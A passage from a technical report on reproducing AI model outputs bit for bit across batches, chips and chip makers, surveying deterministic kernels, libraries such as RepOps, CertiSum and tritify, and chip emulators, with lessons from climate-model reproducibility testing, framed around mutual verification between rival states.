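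Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to several chips. Their kernels add the terms in pairs, then add the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on up a fixed tree. For eight terms, the first four form one half of the tree and the last four form the other. One chip can compute the whole tree, two chips can compute half each, or four chips can start with a pair each, and the additions are the same in every case. With these kernels, each prompt produced the same output in every setup they tested.

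Some uses of a model require drawing tokens at random. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang's developers adopted He's kernels. It explains that PyTorch's standard function for drawing tokens also gives varying results when the batch changes, so the developers wrote a replacement that computes the random numbers from each request's own seed. Xin and colleagues later found that SGLang's seeded outputs still changed when requests in the same batch used different rules for choosing tokens.

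None of this requires special chips. Using standard software on Apple's chips, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical bits whether they processed inputs one at a time or in groups, while the same kind of test produced flips on NVIDIA's chips. They conclude that outputs depend on the batch because of how programmers write kernels, and that floating-point arithmetic does not make this inevitable.

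### What a fixed order costs

Kernels vary their methods to save time, so a fixed method is usually slower. In He's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its standard settings, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The improved version therefore took 61.5% longer than the standard settings, and SGLang's developers reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Zhang and colleagues' kernels, which also keep outputs the same when the number of chips changes, increased the total time by 22% to 63%.

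Gond and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, considered such slowdowns too large for everyday service. Horace He had estimated that his matrix multiplication kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's. On their own test system, Gond and colleagues found it 63% slower, which they attribute partly to hardware features that his kernel does not use. They also point out that in SGLang, a single request that needs a reproducible answer slows down all the others. With 11 requests in progress, the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them required a reproducible answer.

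One alternative lets the server generate tokens by its usual fast methods and then check them. The server recomputes a few dozen tokens at a time in groups of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them. If not, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. Requests that do not need a reproducible answer skip the check. More than half of the requests that were checked needed no correction.

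Later work suggests that the slowdown comes mostly from unoptimised kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two attention kernels, one for when there is enough work to fill the chip and one that spreads a single text over several groups of cores when there is not. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits of the output. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and mostly stopped splitting sums. It calls the slowdown in attention negligible and reports that its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method, which splits sums, in most major cases. These are the company's own assessments, but it used the kernels for a commercially important model, which is some evidence that it found the slowdown acceptable.

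Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs differ when a change in the batch leads the serving program to switch kernels or change a kernel's settings. Their system instead fixes these choices before the server starts. On models spread over four chips, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings. In the same tests, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The tests included heavily loaded servers with growing queues, which helps to explain why the upper figure is so much worse than the one SGLang's developers reported.

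With this system, the run specification has to include the chosen settings, because different settings can produce different text from the same prompt. Xin and colleagues tuned the settings separately for different levels of load. If State A tunes its server for speed and State B tunes its own separately, each server will give the same output every time it repeats a run, but the two servers' outputs may not match.

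### Whether the deterministic modes can be trusted

A server's "deterministic" setting may not cover everything the server does. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of stored results. They also compared generating an answer token by token with reading the finished answer in one go. This last comparison matters for verification because a checker would prefer to read the finished answer, which is much faster than generating it.

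On Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the server read a finished answer instead of generating it. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations produced mismatches in every type of test. Qin and colleagues don't call these mismatches bugs, since the developers may never have intended to cover such cases.

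They then built their own serving program and proved mathematically that batching, storage and scheduling cannot affect its results, provided that certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. Such a proof would be useful to rivals because it covers situations that neither of them thought to test. The proof would still hold if the program computed the same wrong answer every time.

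### Identical bits on one type of chip

Eigen Labs has built a commercial service on exact reruns. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator answers a request and posts a deposit, and anyone who doubts the answer can have others rerun the request. If their outputs differ from the operator's, the operator loses money, which is justified only if honest runs always match.

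The service therefore fixes nearly everything. Each request specifies the type of chip, the version of the driver (the software that controls the chip), the random seed, and a hash of the program's package. The kernels avoid atomic additions and combine subtotals in a fixed tree. Alves and colleagues report that these kernels reach 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library on recent chips.

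To test the system, they ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with NVIDIA H100 chips and hashed the prompt, the scores and the tokens of each run. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. They also varied the hardware:

| Difference between the two runs | Share of runs that matched |
|---|---|
| None (same machine, same chip) | 100% |
| Number of chips, same machine and chip type | 100% |
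| Machine, same chip type | 100% |
| Chip type (A100 and H100, both from NVIDIA) | 0% |

The second row may be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the number of chips changes the output. Eigen Labs built its system on llama.cpp, a program that by default places complete layers on each chip. If the tests used that default, no sum was split between chips, so the results should match.

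In the last row, a difference in the last bit of a single score counts as a mismatch, because the hashes cover the scores as well as the text. The scores on the two chips differed by only about one part in ten million, so much of the text may have been the same. But a hash doesn't show how large a difference is, and even the smallest difference can change which token the model picks when the top two scores are nearly equal.

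Alves and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different execution paths and rounding on the two chips. The A100 and H100 are successive generations from one manufacturer and run software from the same company, yet their outputs never matched. Eigen Labs avoids the problem by requiring everyone who reruns a request to use the same type of chip as the operator. State A and State B could adopt the same rule if both could buy that chip and trusted its maker. If State B insists on chips from its own factories, both sides would have to fix the order of addition, and one side would also have to reproduce the other chip's arithmetic.

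## Can chips from different makers produce identical bits?

Chips from different makers can produce identical bits, but only with software designed for the purpose. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model with eight billion weights for 200 steps on AMD chips and again on NVIDIA chips. Both runs ended with identical weights. With the chipmakers' own software, the runs differed from the first step.

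Engineers get different chips to produce identical bits in three ways. They can make every chip add in the same order and follow the same rounding rules. They can use numbers that add up exactly, so the order doesn't matter. Or they can let one chip run as usual and have another computer reproduce its rounding afterwards.

### What differs between chips

AI chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. NVIDIA calls its version tensor cores. Software controls how the results of many blocks are combined, but it can't change the order of addition within a block, which is built into the circuit.

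*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's A100 adds up products of BF16 numbers. The circuit takes eight products and the running total, finds the largest of the nine, and lines the others up with it in a window 26 bits wide. It drops any bits outside the window, adds what remains as whole numbers, and truncates the result to FP32. Then it repeats the process with the next eight products. Standard arithmetic would instead round to the nearest available number after each addition. Other chip generations group the products differently and keep a different number of bits.

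*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of adding four products: 65,504 × 1, 1 × 0.001, -65,504 × 1 and 1 × 0.001. The two large products cancel, so the exact total is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0.

A language model also needs exponentials, for example to turn scores into probabilities. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies exactly how to round an addition or a multiplication, but it lets chip makers approximate exponentials. NVIDIA's chips use fast circuits with built-in tables for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya found that these circuits' results could be up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) note in *RepDL* that the precision of one reciprocal instruction also varies across x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers.

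Chips can also differ in how they round when they multiply and then add. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 - 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the result is 0. Many chips can do both steps in a single instruction, a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end and gives 0.0001. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a chip's instructions, fuse the steps on some chips and not on others.

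Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero. Donaghy and colleagues explain that Apple's GPUs replace these numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Random number generators also differ between makers, and even on one NVIDIA chip, the numbers generated from a given seed can depend on how the program divides the work among the chip's parallel lanes.

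Some products from the same maker produce identical numbers. Cankaya ran the same prompt through one model on seven NVIDIA products. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, and two versions of the H100 matched each other and the newer H200. Every other pair differed, including the A100 and the A40, which NVIDIA sells as the same generation.

These differences are large enough to change the text. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the question set, 31% to 100% of the questions produced different text on at least one pair of chips.

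### One order of addition on every chip

RepOps, a library from Gensyn, gets identical results from different chips by making them all follow the same rules. *Verde* describes the method for matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of products. The chip may compute many of these sums at once, but it adds the terms within each sum one by one, from first to last.

Donaghy and colleagues describe the other rules, which generally hold every machine to the behaviour of the least capable one. RepOps never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It replaces numbers very close to zero with zero on every chip, because Apple's chips do so. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers don't depend on how a program divides the work.

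How much slower this makes a model depends on the chip and on the software used for comparison. *Verde* says in its introduction that large matrix multiplications take less than 30% longer, but it measured about 35% on one NVIDIA chip and 60% to 70% on another. On an A100, a Llama model with about one billion weights took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train. On the T4, a chip with less memory, the same model took 218% longer to run. All these tests used FP32 numbers and NVIDIA chips.

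By 2026, RepOps also ran on Apple GPUs and on x86 and ARM processors. But when Donaghy and colleagues trained their Open-1B model with it, they measured a much larger slowdown than in the 2025 tests. Optimised PyTorch was 5 to 7 times as fast as RepOps in the 8-bit mode they used, and 12 times as fast as RepOps in BF16 on a single server. Much of the change is probably because the 2026 baseline used BF16, which matrix units process far faster than the FP32 used on both sides of the 2025 comparison. They describe RepOps as proprietary, so a state would want to inspect the source code before relying on it.

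Microsoft Research's open-source RepDL library follows two principles. The first is correct rounding, which means returning the representable number closest to the exact answer, even for exponentials and logarithms. Only one number fits that description (a fixed rule settles ties), so every chip has to give the same result. The second is a fixed order of operations for every calculation built from these basic ones. When a formula can be arranged in several ways, the library gives each arrangement its own name, so programmers always know which one the chip will compute.

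Like RepOps, RepDL normally adds the numbers in each sum in order, from first to last. Xie and colleagues explain that this need not waste a chip's capacity, because its cores can work on different sums at the same time. In one well-known image model, some layers compute 802,816 separate sums for a single image, far more than the 6,912 general-purpose cores on an A100.

Anyone can test the library on a small scale, because its code page, Microsoft's *RepDL*, includes a program that trains a model to recognise handwritten digits and lists the hash that the trained model should have on any device. The library still covers only some of PyTorch's functions. It also works only in FP32, because matrix units handle shorter formats in ways that no standard defines. Xie and colleagues call the slowdown mild but give no figures. Microsoft labels RepDL a research project that is not for production use.

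RepDL and RepOps each give the same bits everywhere, but the same model could give different bits under each library because RepDL allows fused multiply-adds and RepOps forbids them. State A and State B would have to name one library in the run specification.

Cooper and colleagues started from LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues that combines 16-bit storage with FP32 calculation. LayerCast leaves the order of addition to NVIDIA's library, which uses different kernels on different chips. Cooper and colleagues tried it on seven matrix multiplications, and none gave the same bits on all three of their chips. The differences were tiny, so at most 0.51% of the answers in any test changed.

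Higher precision cannot reduce that figure to zero. The number of near-ties between tokens shrinks only roughly in proportion to the gap between their scores, so making rounding errors ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer.

Their own program, ReproFuse, also fixes the order. It avoids the matrix units and uses standard FP32 fused multiply-adds on the chip's general-purpose cores. It chooses its settings from the shape of the matrices alone, without an autotuner, a tool that times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran an autotuner on their three chips, it picked the same version on all of them for only three of nine matrix shapes.

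With ReproFuse, all seven multiplications matched on all three chips. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, largely because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits and expands them only inside the chip's cores.

ReproFuse does not cover attention, which still uses ordinary kernels. Even so, the text matched on all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the text differed for one question because the H100 used a different attention kernel, which produced an exact tie between two tokens. The scores used to choose each token were identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% when either chip was compared with the H100. Two states would therefore nearly always see a match if they hashed the text, but not if they hashed the scores.

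Some mismatches in these experiments came from the prompts rather than the arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. This affected up to 37.6% of the comparisons in a test until Cooper and colleagues used the same date in every prompt. State A and State B would need to do the same, since they may well run their model on different days.

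### Sums that need no rounding

If every intermediate total fits in the available digits, a chip never has to round. All orders of addition then give the same result, and differences in how chips round no longer matter.

CertiSum relies on this fact. It trains models in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Those bits encode one of 15 values from -6 to 6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. Every number is therefore a whole multiple of some small unit, and so is every product. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, so if the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than 2^24 units, no partial total needs rounding.

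Checking this directly for every sum would take as long as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum first tries a quick upper bound. It records the largest number in each row and the row's total, again ignoring signs. If one row totals 40,000 units and the largest number in the other is 96 units, the products can add up to at most 40,000 × 96, or 3.84 million. This is below the limit, so the program accepts the chip's result as exact. If the quick bound is too high, the program tries tighter bounds, and if those fail, it recomputes the sum with exact arithmetic. For attention, and for nearly all the sums that determine how to adjust the weights, it uses exact arithmetic without trying the bounds first.

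Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one chip and then four, with web text and with source code. The training loss, which measures the model's error, matched to the last bit at all 200 steps, and hashes of the final weights matched too. When they used the makers' own libraries instead, the loss typically differed by about 1%, and at one step by 20%.

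On the AMD chip, each training step with CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic for large inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for small ones. For the large inputs, CertiSum was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training. Rhyner and colleagues tested text generation only on AMD chips, where 32 short answers were the same whether the model handled the questions one or four at a time, and whether it ran on one chip or four.

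To use CertiSum, the two states would need a model that uses four-bit numbers. They could convert a model trained in 16 bits, but the conversion would change some of its answers.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) removes floating-point numbers from inference. Karim's program, tritify, converts the weights to whole numbers before the run. It then adds and multiplies only whole numbers, takes exponentials from a table, and rounds by a fixed rule whenever it rescales a result. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so dividing the work differently among cores or machines doesn't change the result.

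Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, produced scores with the same hash on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and an AMD server with an x86 processor. On a GPU, Karim has so far shown a match only for a single matrix multiplication on an Apple M3 Max, not for a whole model. Karim also describes a similar project, Barry's detllm, which got the same hash for a small model on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors.

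The conversion loses some accuracy. On a test text of 512 tokens, the integer version chose the same next token as the original at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. Karim also tested two larger models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The integer and original versions chose the same experts in 508 of 512 cases for one model and 448 of 480 for the other.

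Rivals could still check each other despite this loss, because both would run the integer version. But if they tested the original model before agreeing to it, they would have to repeat the tests on the integer version.

An early mistake in tritify shows why. For one model, the program set a small constant to 0.000001 instead of 0.00001, so it chose the same experts as the original in only 45.5% of cases. Karim had already run this faulty version across six machines in three locations, and the hash matched the single-machine result.

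Karim claims no gain in speed over floating-point arithmetic. In the largest test, three machines shared a model with 107 billion weights and took more than ten minutes to load it and answer "The capital of France is Paris." The hash again matched that of a single machine. Results still depend on how the program batches its work, because it scales each group of numbers by the largest in the group. According to Karim, detllm avoids this problem.

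### Imitating another chip's rounding

The methods described so far require special software in the original run. A company that serves millions of customers may not accept the slowdown this software causes, and in private replay the run may be over before anyone decides to check it. Alternatively, the original run can use its normal software, and the verifier can reproduce every rounding afterwards.

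To do this, the verifier has to know how the matrix units work, and NVIDIA does not publish all the details. Badash and colleagues work them out by experiment. To find the order of addition, they make some of the products in a block very large, with signs chosen so that they cancel out, and make the rest very small. If the chip adds the large products to each other first, they cancel before the small ones are added, and the total is the same as if the large products had been zero. Otherwise, the chip adds a small product to a large one and loses the small one in rounding. By repeating this for every possible selection of large products, they find out which products the chip combines first. Other tests show how many digits the chip keeps, which way it rounds and how it handles numbers near zero.

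They used the results to build Hawkeye, a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced the output of 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA chips, in three number formats. Cooper and colleagues describe this approach as about ten times slower. According to Cankaya, the group behind another simulator, MMA-Sim, has also worked out the arithmetic of AMD's MI200 and MI300 chips.

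Cankaya's work covers the parts of a language model other than matrix multiplication. Cankaya first tested ordinary serving software and found that its results repeated bit for bit as long as the conditions stayed the same and no kernel used atomic additions. Results did not repeat for some models with compressed weights, because their kernels used atomic additions. Switching to a different kernel fixed this for one of these models.

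To make a run repeatable, its operator has to record five things:

1. The type of chip.
2. The exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that the operator uses.
3. How the operator divides the model among chips, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer.
4. The versions of all the software, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step.

Only the batch size changes during a run, so the extra record is one number per step. An operator with batch-invariant kernels could leave it out. But Cankaya points out that with such kernels, a verifier could no longer tell from the output whether the operator had added unreported requests to the batch.

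A verifier with these records and the same type of chip can repeat the run. For verifiers without the chip, Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors. It imitates the chip's matrix units and its approximate exponentials. To imitate the exponentials, Cankaya ran one instruction on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

The emulator also has to use the same kernels as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernels the library uses, and so catalogued them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* is further evidence that outsiders can reconstruct this closed library. Its kernels match cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and two newer chips, except where cuBLAS has a bug the project uncovered.

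Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. For an attention block and a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from an A100. The feed-forward block, the other main part of each layer, also matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. A complete pass through all 36 layers matched on the A100 for short texts. The one failure was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the results of one multiplication differed because NVIDIA's library had switched to a kernel that the emulator does not model.

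So far the emulator covers only inference on NVIDIA chips. It handles dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Cankaya expects the emulator to extend to these because they need no new kinds of arithmetic. Atomic additions would make training harder to emulate. The emulator is also slow. Cankaya estimates that imitating the order of addition multiplies the work by at least ten, so a verifier would check only a sample of a large operator's runs.

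If a treaty required the model to answer only one question a year, the rerun could be slow. The two states could specify the arithmetic of an A100 and a particular software version. State A would run the model on A100s, and State B would emulate them on processors it had made itself, after checking the emulator against an A100 it had bought. If a hidden fault in the American chips affected the run, the outputs would probably differ, whereas if both states used A100s, they would get the same faulty output and not notice the fault.

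### AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips

AMD's chips have received the most attention after NVIDIA's. CertiSum provides the strongest evidence because it covers complete training steps on both makers' chips. A forum post, *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran*, reports that special versions of exponentials and similar functions gave the same bits on several NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, but took three to four times as long as the standard ones. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* also presents two tools, one for NVIDIA kernels and one for AMD kernels, that check whether two compiled kernels will always give the same bits. Neither tool can show that an NVIDIA kernel matches an AMD one.

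None of these projects reports a test on AI chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei. Of these, Huawei's Ascend chips matter most for a check between the United States and China, because China would have the same reason to distrust American chips as State B has in the missile example.

The requirements for such a check depend on the method. To impose one order of addition, engineers would have to write kernels for Ascend, and the chip would have to follow the IEEE 754 standard for FP32. Cooper and colleagues think their approach should work on any chip that follows that standard, but they call matching results across makers an open problem. CertiSum would require Ascend's matrix units to return the exact total whenever it fits in FP32, and either country could test whether they do. To imitate the chip, American engineers would need either an Ascend to experiment on or Huawei's documentation. The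 two countries could also run a small model on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, using RepOps or tritify, which already exist.

Whoever reruns a model needs the weights, the input and the prompt. The last column of the table lists what else the parties have to disclose.

| Method | Speed cost | Chips with matching results | Who must disclose what |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | 58% longer for inference with a small Llama model; 5 to 12 times as long as optimised PyTorch for training | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM processors | Both parties: the library version. Gensyn: the source code, if the parties want to inspect it |
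| RepDL | "Mild", with no figures | Ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Both parties: the library version; the code is public |
| ReproFuse | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100, except for attention | Both parties: the kernel settings; the code is public |
| CertiSum | 12% to 77% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | Both parties: that they used CertiSum, and the order of the training data |
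| tritify | No gain over floating-point arithmetic | ARM and x86 processors; one multiplication on an Apple GPU | Both parties: the integer weights and how they batch the work |
| Hawkeye | None for the original run; the rerun is about ten times slower | Three generations of NVIDIA chip, for matrix multiplication only | The operator: the type of chip |
| Cankaya's emulator | None for the original run; at least ten times the work for the rerun | NVIDIA A100, L40, L40S and H100 | The operator: all five recorded items |

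## What have climate modelling and scientific computing learned about reproducing results?

Climate modellers ran into the rounding problem decades before AI developers did, because they often move the same model from one supercomputer to another. The simulated atmosphere is chaotic, so a difference in the last bit of one number grows until two runs show different weather on the same day. Some scientists make the runs match bit for bit, while others let the bits differ and test whether the simulated climate is still the same. Both methods work among colleagues, but the second offers little protection against a rival who wants to cheat.

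### How a last-bit difference changes the weather

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculates how the wind, temperature and humidity in each cell change over a short time step. Each step starts from the results of the one before, so a rounding difference grows as the model runs. *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model* (Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues, 2020) gives a doubling time of two to three days. At that rate, a difference in the fourteenth decimal place would take about four months to grow to 1.

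The difference can grow much faster, because some of a model's formulas turn a tiny change in input into a large change in output. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) report in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* that differences of this size in starting temperatures grow within hours to the size of the errors in a weather forecast's starting data.

In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) rewrote a few lines of code in MPAS-A, another model of the atmosphere. The new code was mathematically equivalent but probably changed the order of some operations. After six simulated hours, wind speeds in the two versions typically differed by 0.12 metres per second, but at one grid point they differed by 8.4.

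Two runs of a climate model can produce different weather but the same climate. One run may have rain in Paris on 10 March and the other none, while both have the same average March rainfall there.

### Making the bits match

Climate modellers have traditionally tested new code by checking that its output matches the old code's bit for bit. If a programmer tidies up a routine and the output stays identical, the change has not broken anything that the run used. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), a widely used American climate model, should repeat its output exactly on the same machine with the same settings and number of processors.

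These comparisons matter because nobody has an independent right answer to check a simulation against. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (2025) calls this the "oracle" problem and notes that several ocean models therefore come with reference output for users to compare with their own. The developers of one model also rotate its map by 90 degrees and check that the results do not change.

Running a program on a different number of processors often produces results that don't match exactly, as does running an AI model on a different number of chips. *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, 2020) solves this with a method that gives the same total whatever order the numbers are added in. The method cuts each number into slices, sorts the slices into bins by size, and adds up each bin. The slices are short enough for each bin's total to fit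 in the available digits, so nothing needs rounding until the end.

A simplified decimal version shows how this works. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 3,127, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.41. Ordinary addition gives 3,127 or 3,128, depending on the order. With bins for hundreds, ones and hundredths, the slices are:

| Number | Hundreds | Ones | Hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,127 | 31 | 27 | 0 |
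| 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | 125 |

The three totals are the same whatever order the numbers are added in. The computer combines them into 3,128.25 and rounds once, to 3,128. It could save work by keeping only the two largest bins. The answer would then be 3,127, which is less accurate but still doesn't depend on the order.

Summing n numbers with this method takes about 9n floating-point operations and 3n bitwise operations, whereas ordinary summation takes n - 1 additions. The method also stores six numbers for each running total instead of one. When a sum is spread over many processors, the slowdown may be smaller than these counts imply, because communication between processors can take most of the time and the method needs only one round of it.

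Ahrens and colleagues mention a use close to mutual rerunning, in which the parties to a contract must agree on the result of a simulation, such as one that tests whether a proposed building would survive an earthquake. But their method removes only the differences caused by the order of addition, so results may still differ between machines that use different compilers or different functions for logarithms and sines.

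RepOps would require State A and State B to agree on an order of addition, but binned summation would not. However, they would have to do without the fast matrix units in AI chips, because those units add up blocks of products before any software can sort the products into bins.

### Testing the climate instead of the bits

A new compiler or supercomputer usually changes some bits of a climate model's output. CESM's developers used to deal with this by simulating about 400 years on the new machine, comparing the results with those from a trusted one, and asking a senior climate scientist to approve them. This was slow and subjective. Baker and colleagues replaced it with a statistical test, which works as follows:

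1. The developers run the model 151 times on a trusted machine. Each run covers one year and differs from the others only by random changes of about 10^-14 in the starting temperatures.
2. For each run, they average 120 variables, such as temperature and cloud cover, over the whole globe and the whole year.
3. They combine these averages into new quantities, called principal components, that are uncorrelated with each other. They keep the first 50 and record how much each one varies across the 151 runs.
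4. A user who wants to test a new machine runs the model there three times, also for one year each.
5. A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the average of the trusted runs.
6. The new machine fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The third step lets the test detect unusual combinations. Price-Broncucia and colleagues give the example of heavy rain and a cloudless sky. Either could occur in a normal run, but both together would suggest an error.

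The rule in the last step keeps false alarms rare. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations from its average 4.55% of the time. The chance of this happening in at least two of three runs is 3 × 0.0455² × 0.9545 + 0.0455³, or about 0.6%. If the 50 components vary independently, the chance that three or more of them fail this way is about 0.35%. Real ensembles don't fit these assumptions exactly, and Baker and colleagues chose their settings to give a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

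They then tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew, and on other supercomputers:

| Change | Set-ups tested | Set-ups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Different compilers or compiler settings, expected to be harmless | 5 | 0 |
| Altered physical settings, expected to change the climate | 11 | 10 |
| Other supercomputers, expected to be harmless | 9 | 3 |

The altered setting that passed the test determines how the model smooths out small-scale motion. Changing it probably affected extremes, such as the heaviest rainfall, but not the yearly global averages that the test uses.

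The three failures on other supercomputers were narrow, with four or five failing components when three are enough to fail the test. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test eight times on two of these machines, each machine sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The 0.5% false-alarm rate therefore applies to repeated runs of the trusted set-up, and honest users of other machines may see more false alarms.

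The method has also found bugs. An early version failed decisively on one supercomputer and passed on all the others. The developers eventually traced the problem to cloud-generating code that went wrong only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Later, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which leads CESM's development, used the test to compare its new supercomputer with the old one, according to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018).

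### Faster tests and a move to GPUs

Newer versions of the test need only a few simulated hours, because the effects of a change appear in the averages almost immediately. But the model has grown. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that a recent version of CESM has 275 usable output variables and that the test needs 130 components. With the old limit of two standard deviations, the formula above would give false alarms more than 4% of the time. They widened the limit to 2.24 and increased the number of trusted runs to 1,800, which brought the rate back to about 0.5%.

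They also adapted the test to MPAS-A. Harmless changes, such as a different compiler or more processors, failed in fewer than 0.5% of trials. Changing any of four physical settings by 10% failed every time. Unexpectedly, moving the model to a new supercomputer with its default settings failed in 88% of trials, because of the fused multiply-add, an instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Turning it off cut the failure rate to 0.1%.

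In principle, the fused instruction is the more accurate of the two. The test can show that two set-ups differ, but not which one is right.

Modellers still find the test useful because it can catch mistakes that the size of a difference doesn't reveal. Alongside the correct rewrite of MPAS-A, Price-Broncucia and colleagues wrote a faulty version with an off-by-one error in a formula. Both versions changed the wind by a typical 0.12 metres per second, so a programmer could not have told them apart by the size of the change. The correct version failed the consistency test in 0.22% of trials, while the faulty one failed in all of them. The test has recently caught similar mistakes in CESM code that programmers were rewriting for GPUs.

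Tests that rely on global averages can still miss differences. In an ocean model, averaging completely hid the effects of some changes. *HECT* (2020) proposes a test that uses the detailed output instead. The test looks for differences between the trusted runs and the new ones with a classifier, a program that estimates which of two groups a sample belongs to.

### One model on two supercomputers

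Many European institutions develop and run the climate model EC-Earth together, often on different machines. Massonnet and colleagues tested whether a simulation could start on one supercomputer and continue on another without changing the simulated climate. They ran the model on one machine in Reading, England, and one in Barcelona. The machines differed in processors, compiler version and software libraries.

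They first confirmed that the model repeated its results bit for bit when nothing changed. Then they ran five 20-year simulations on each machine, with tiny differences in the starting sea temperatures. For each of 13 variables, they calculated how far each simulation was from a common set of observations, then tested whether the five Reading simulations' distances and the five Barcelona simulations' distances could have come from the same distribution.

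With version 3.1 of the model, four of the 13 variables differed by more than chance would readily explain. The largest differences were around Antarctica, where the two machines produced clearly different amounts of winter sea ice. Surface saltiness there already differed on the first simulated day, which chaos alone could hardly explain. Massonnet and colleagues suspect that a routine for river water used a list of numbers that the program had never properly set up, so the values in it depended on the compiler.

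The team had run version 3.1 with one compiler setting off because the program would not run with it on. That was a warning sign, since the setting stops the program at errors such as division by zero. With version 3.2, none of the 13 variables differed significantly between the machines.

This second result is weaker than it looks. With only five simulations per machine, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the two averages are at least two standard deviations apart, so it could easily have missed smaller differences. Massonnet and colleagues recommend assuming that a climate model will give different results on a new machine until someone has shown otherwise. The EC-Earth consortium has adopted their procedure as a standard test.

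If State A and State B ran a program with such a bug, they would get different answers without either of them cheating. They can reduce this risk by running the agreed program with all error checks turned on before they sign anything.

### Identical results from home computers

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, chose exact matching for a problem that is also chaotic. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, they simulated protons circling in it for up to a million turns to see which ones would stay on course. They needed far more computing power than they had, so they asked the public to lend idle PCs through a project called LHC@home. *Massive Tracking on Heterogeneous Platforms* (McIntosh, Schmidt and de Dinechin, 2006) describes how the project got identical results from these machines.

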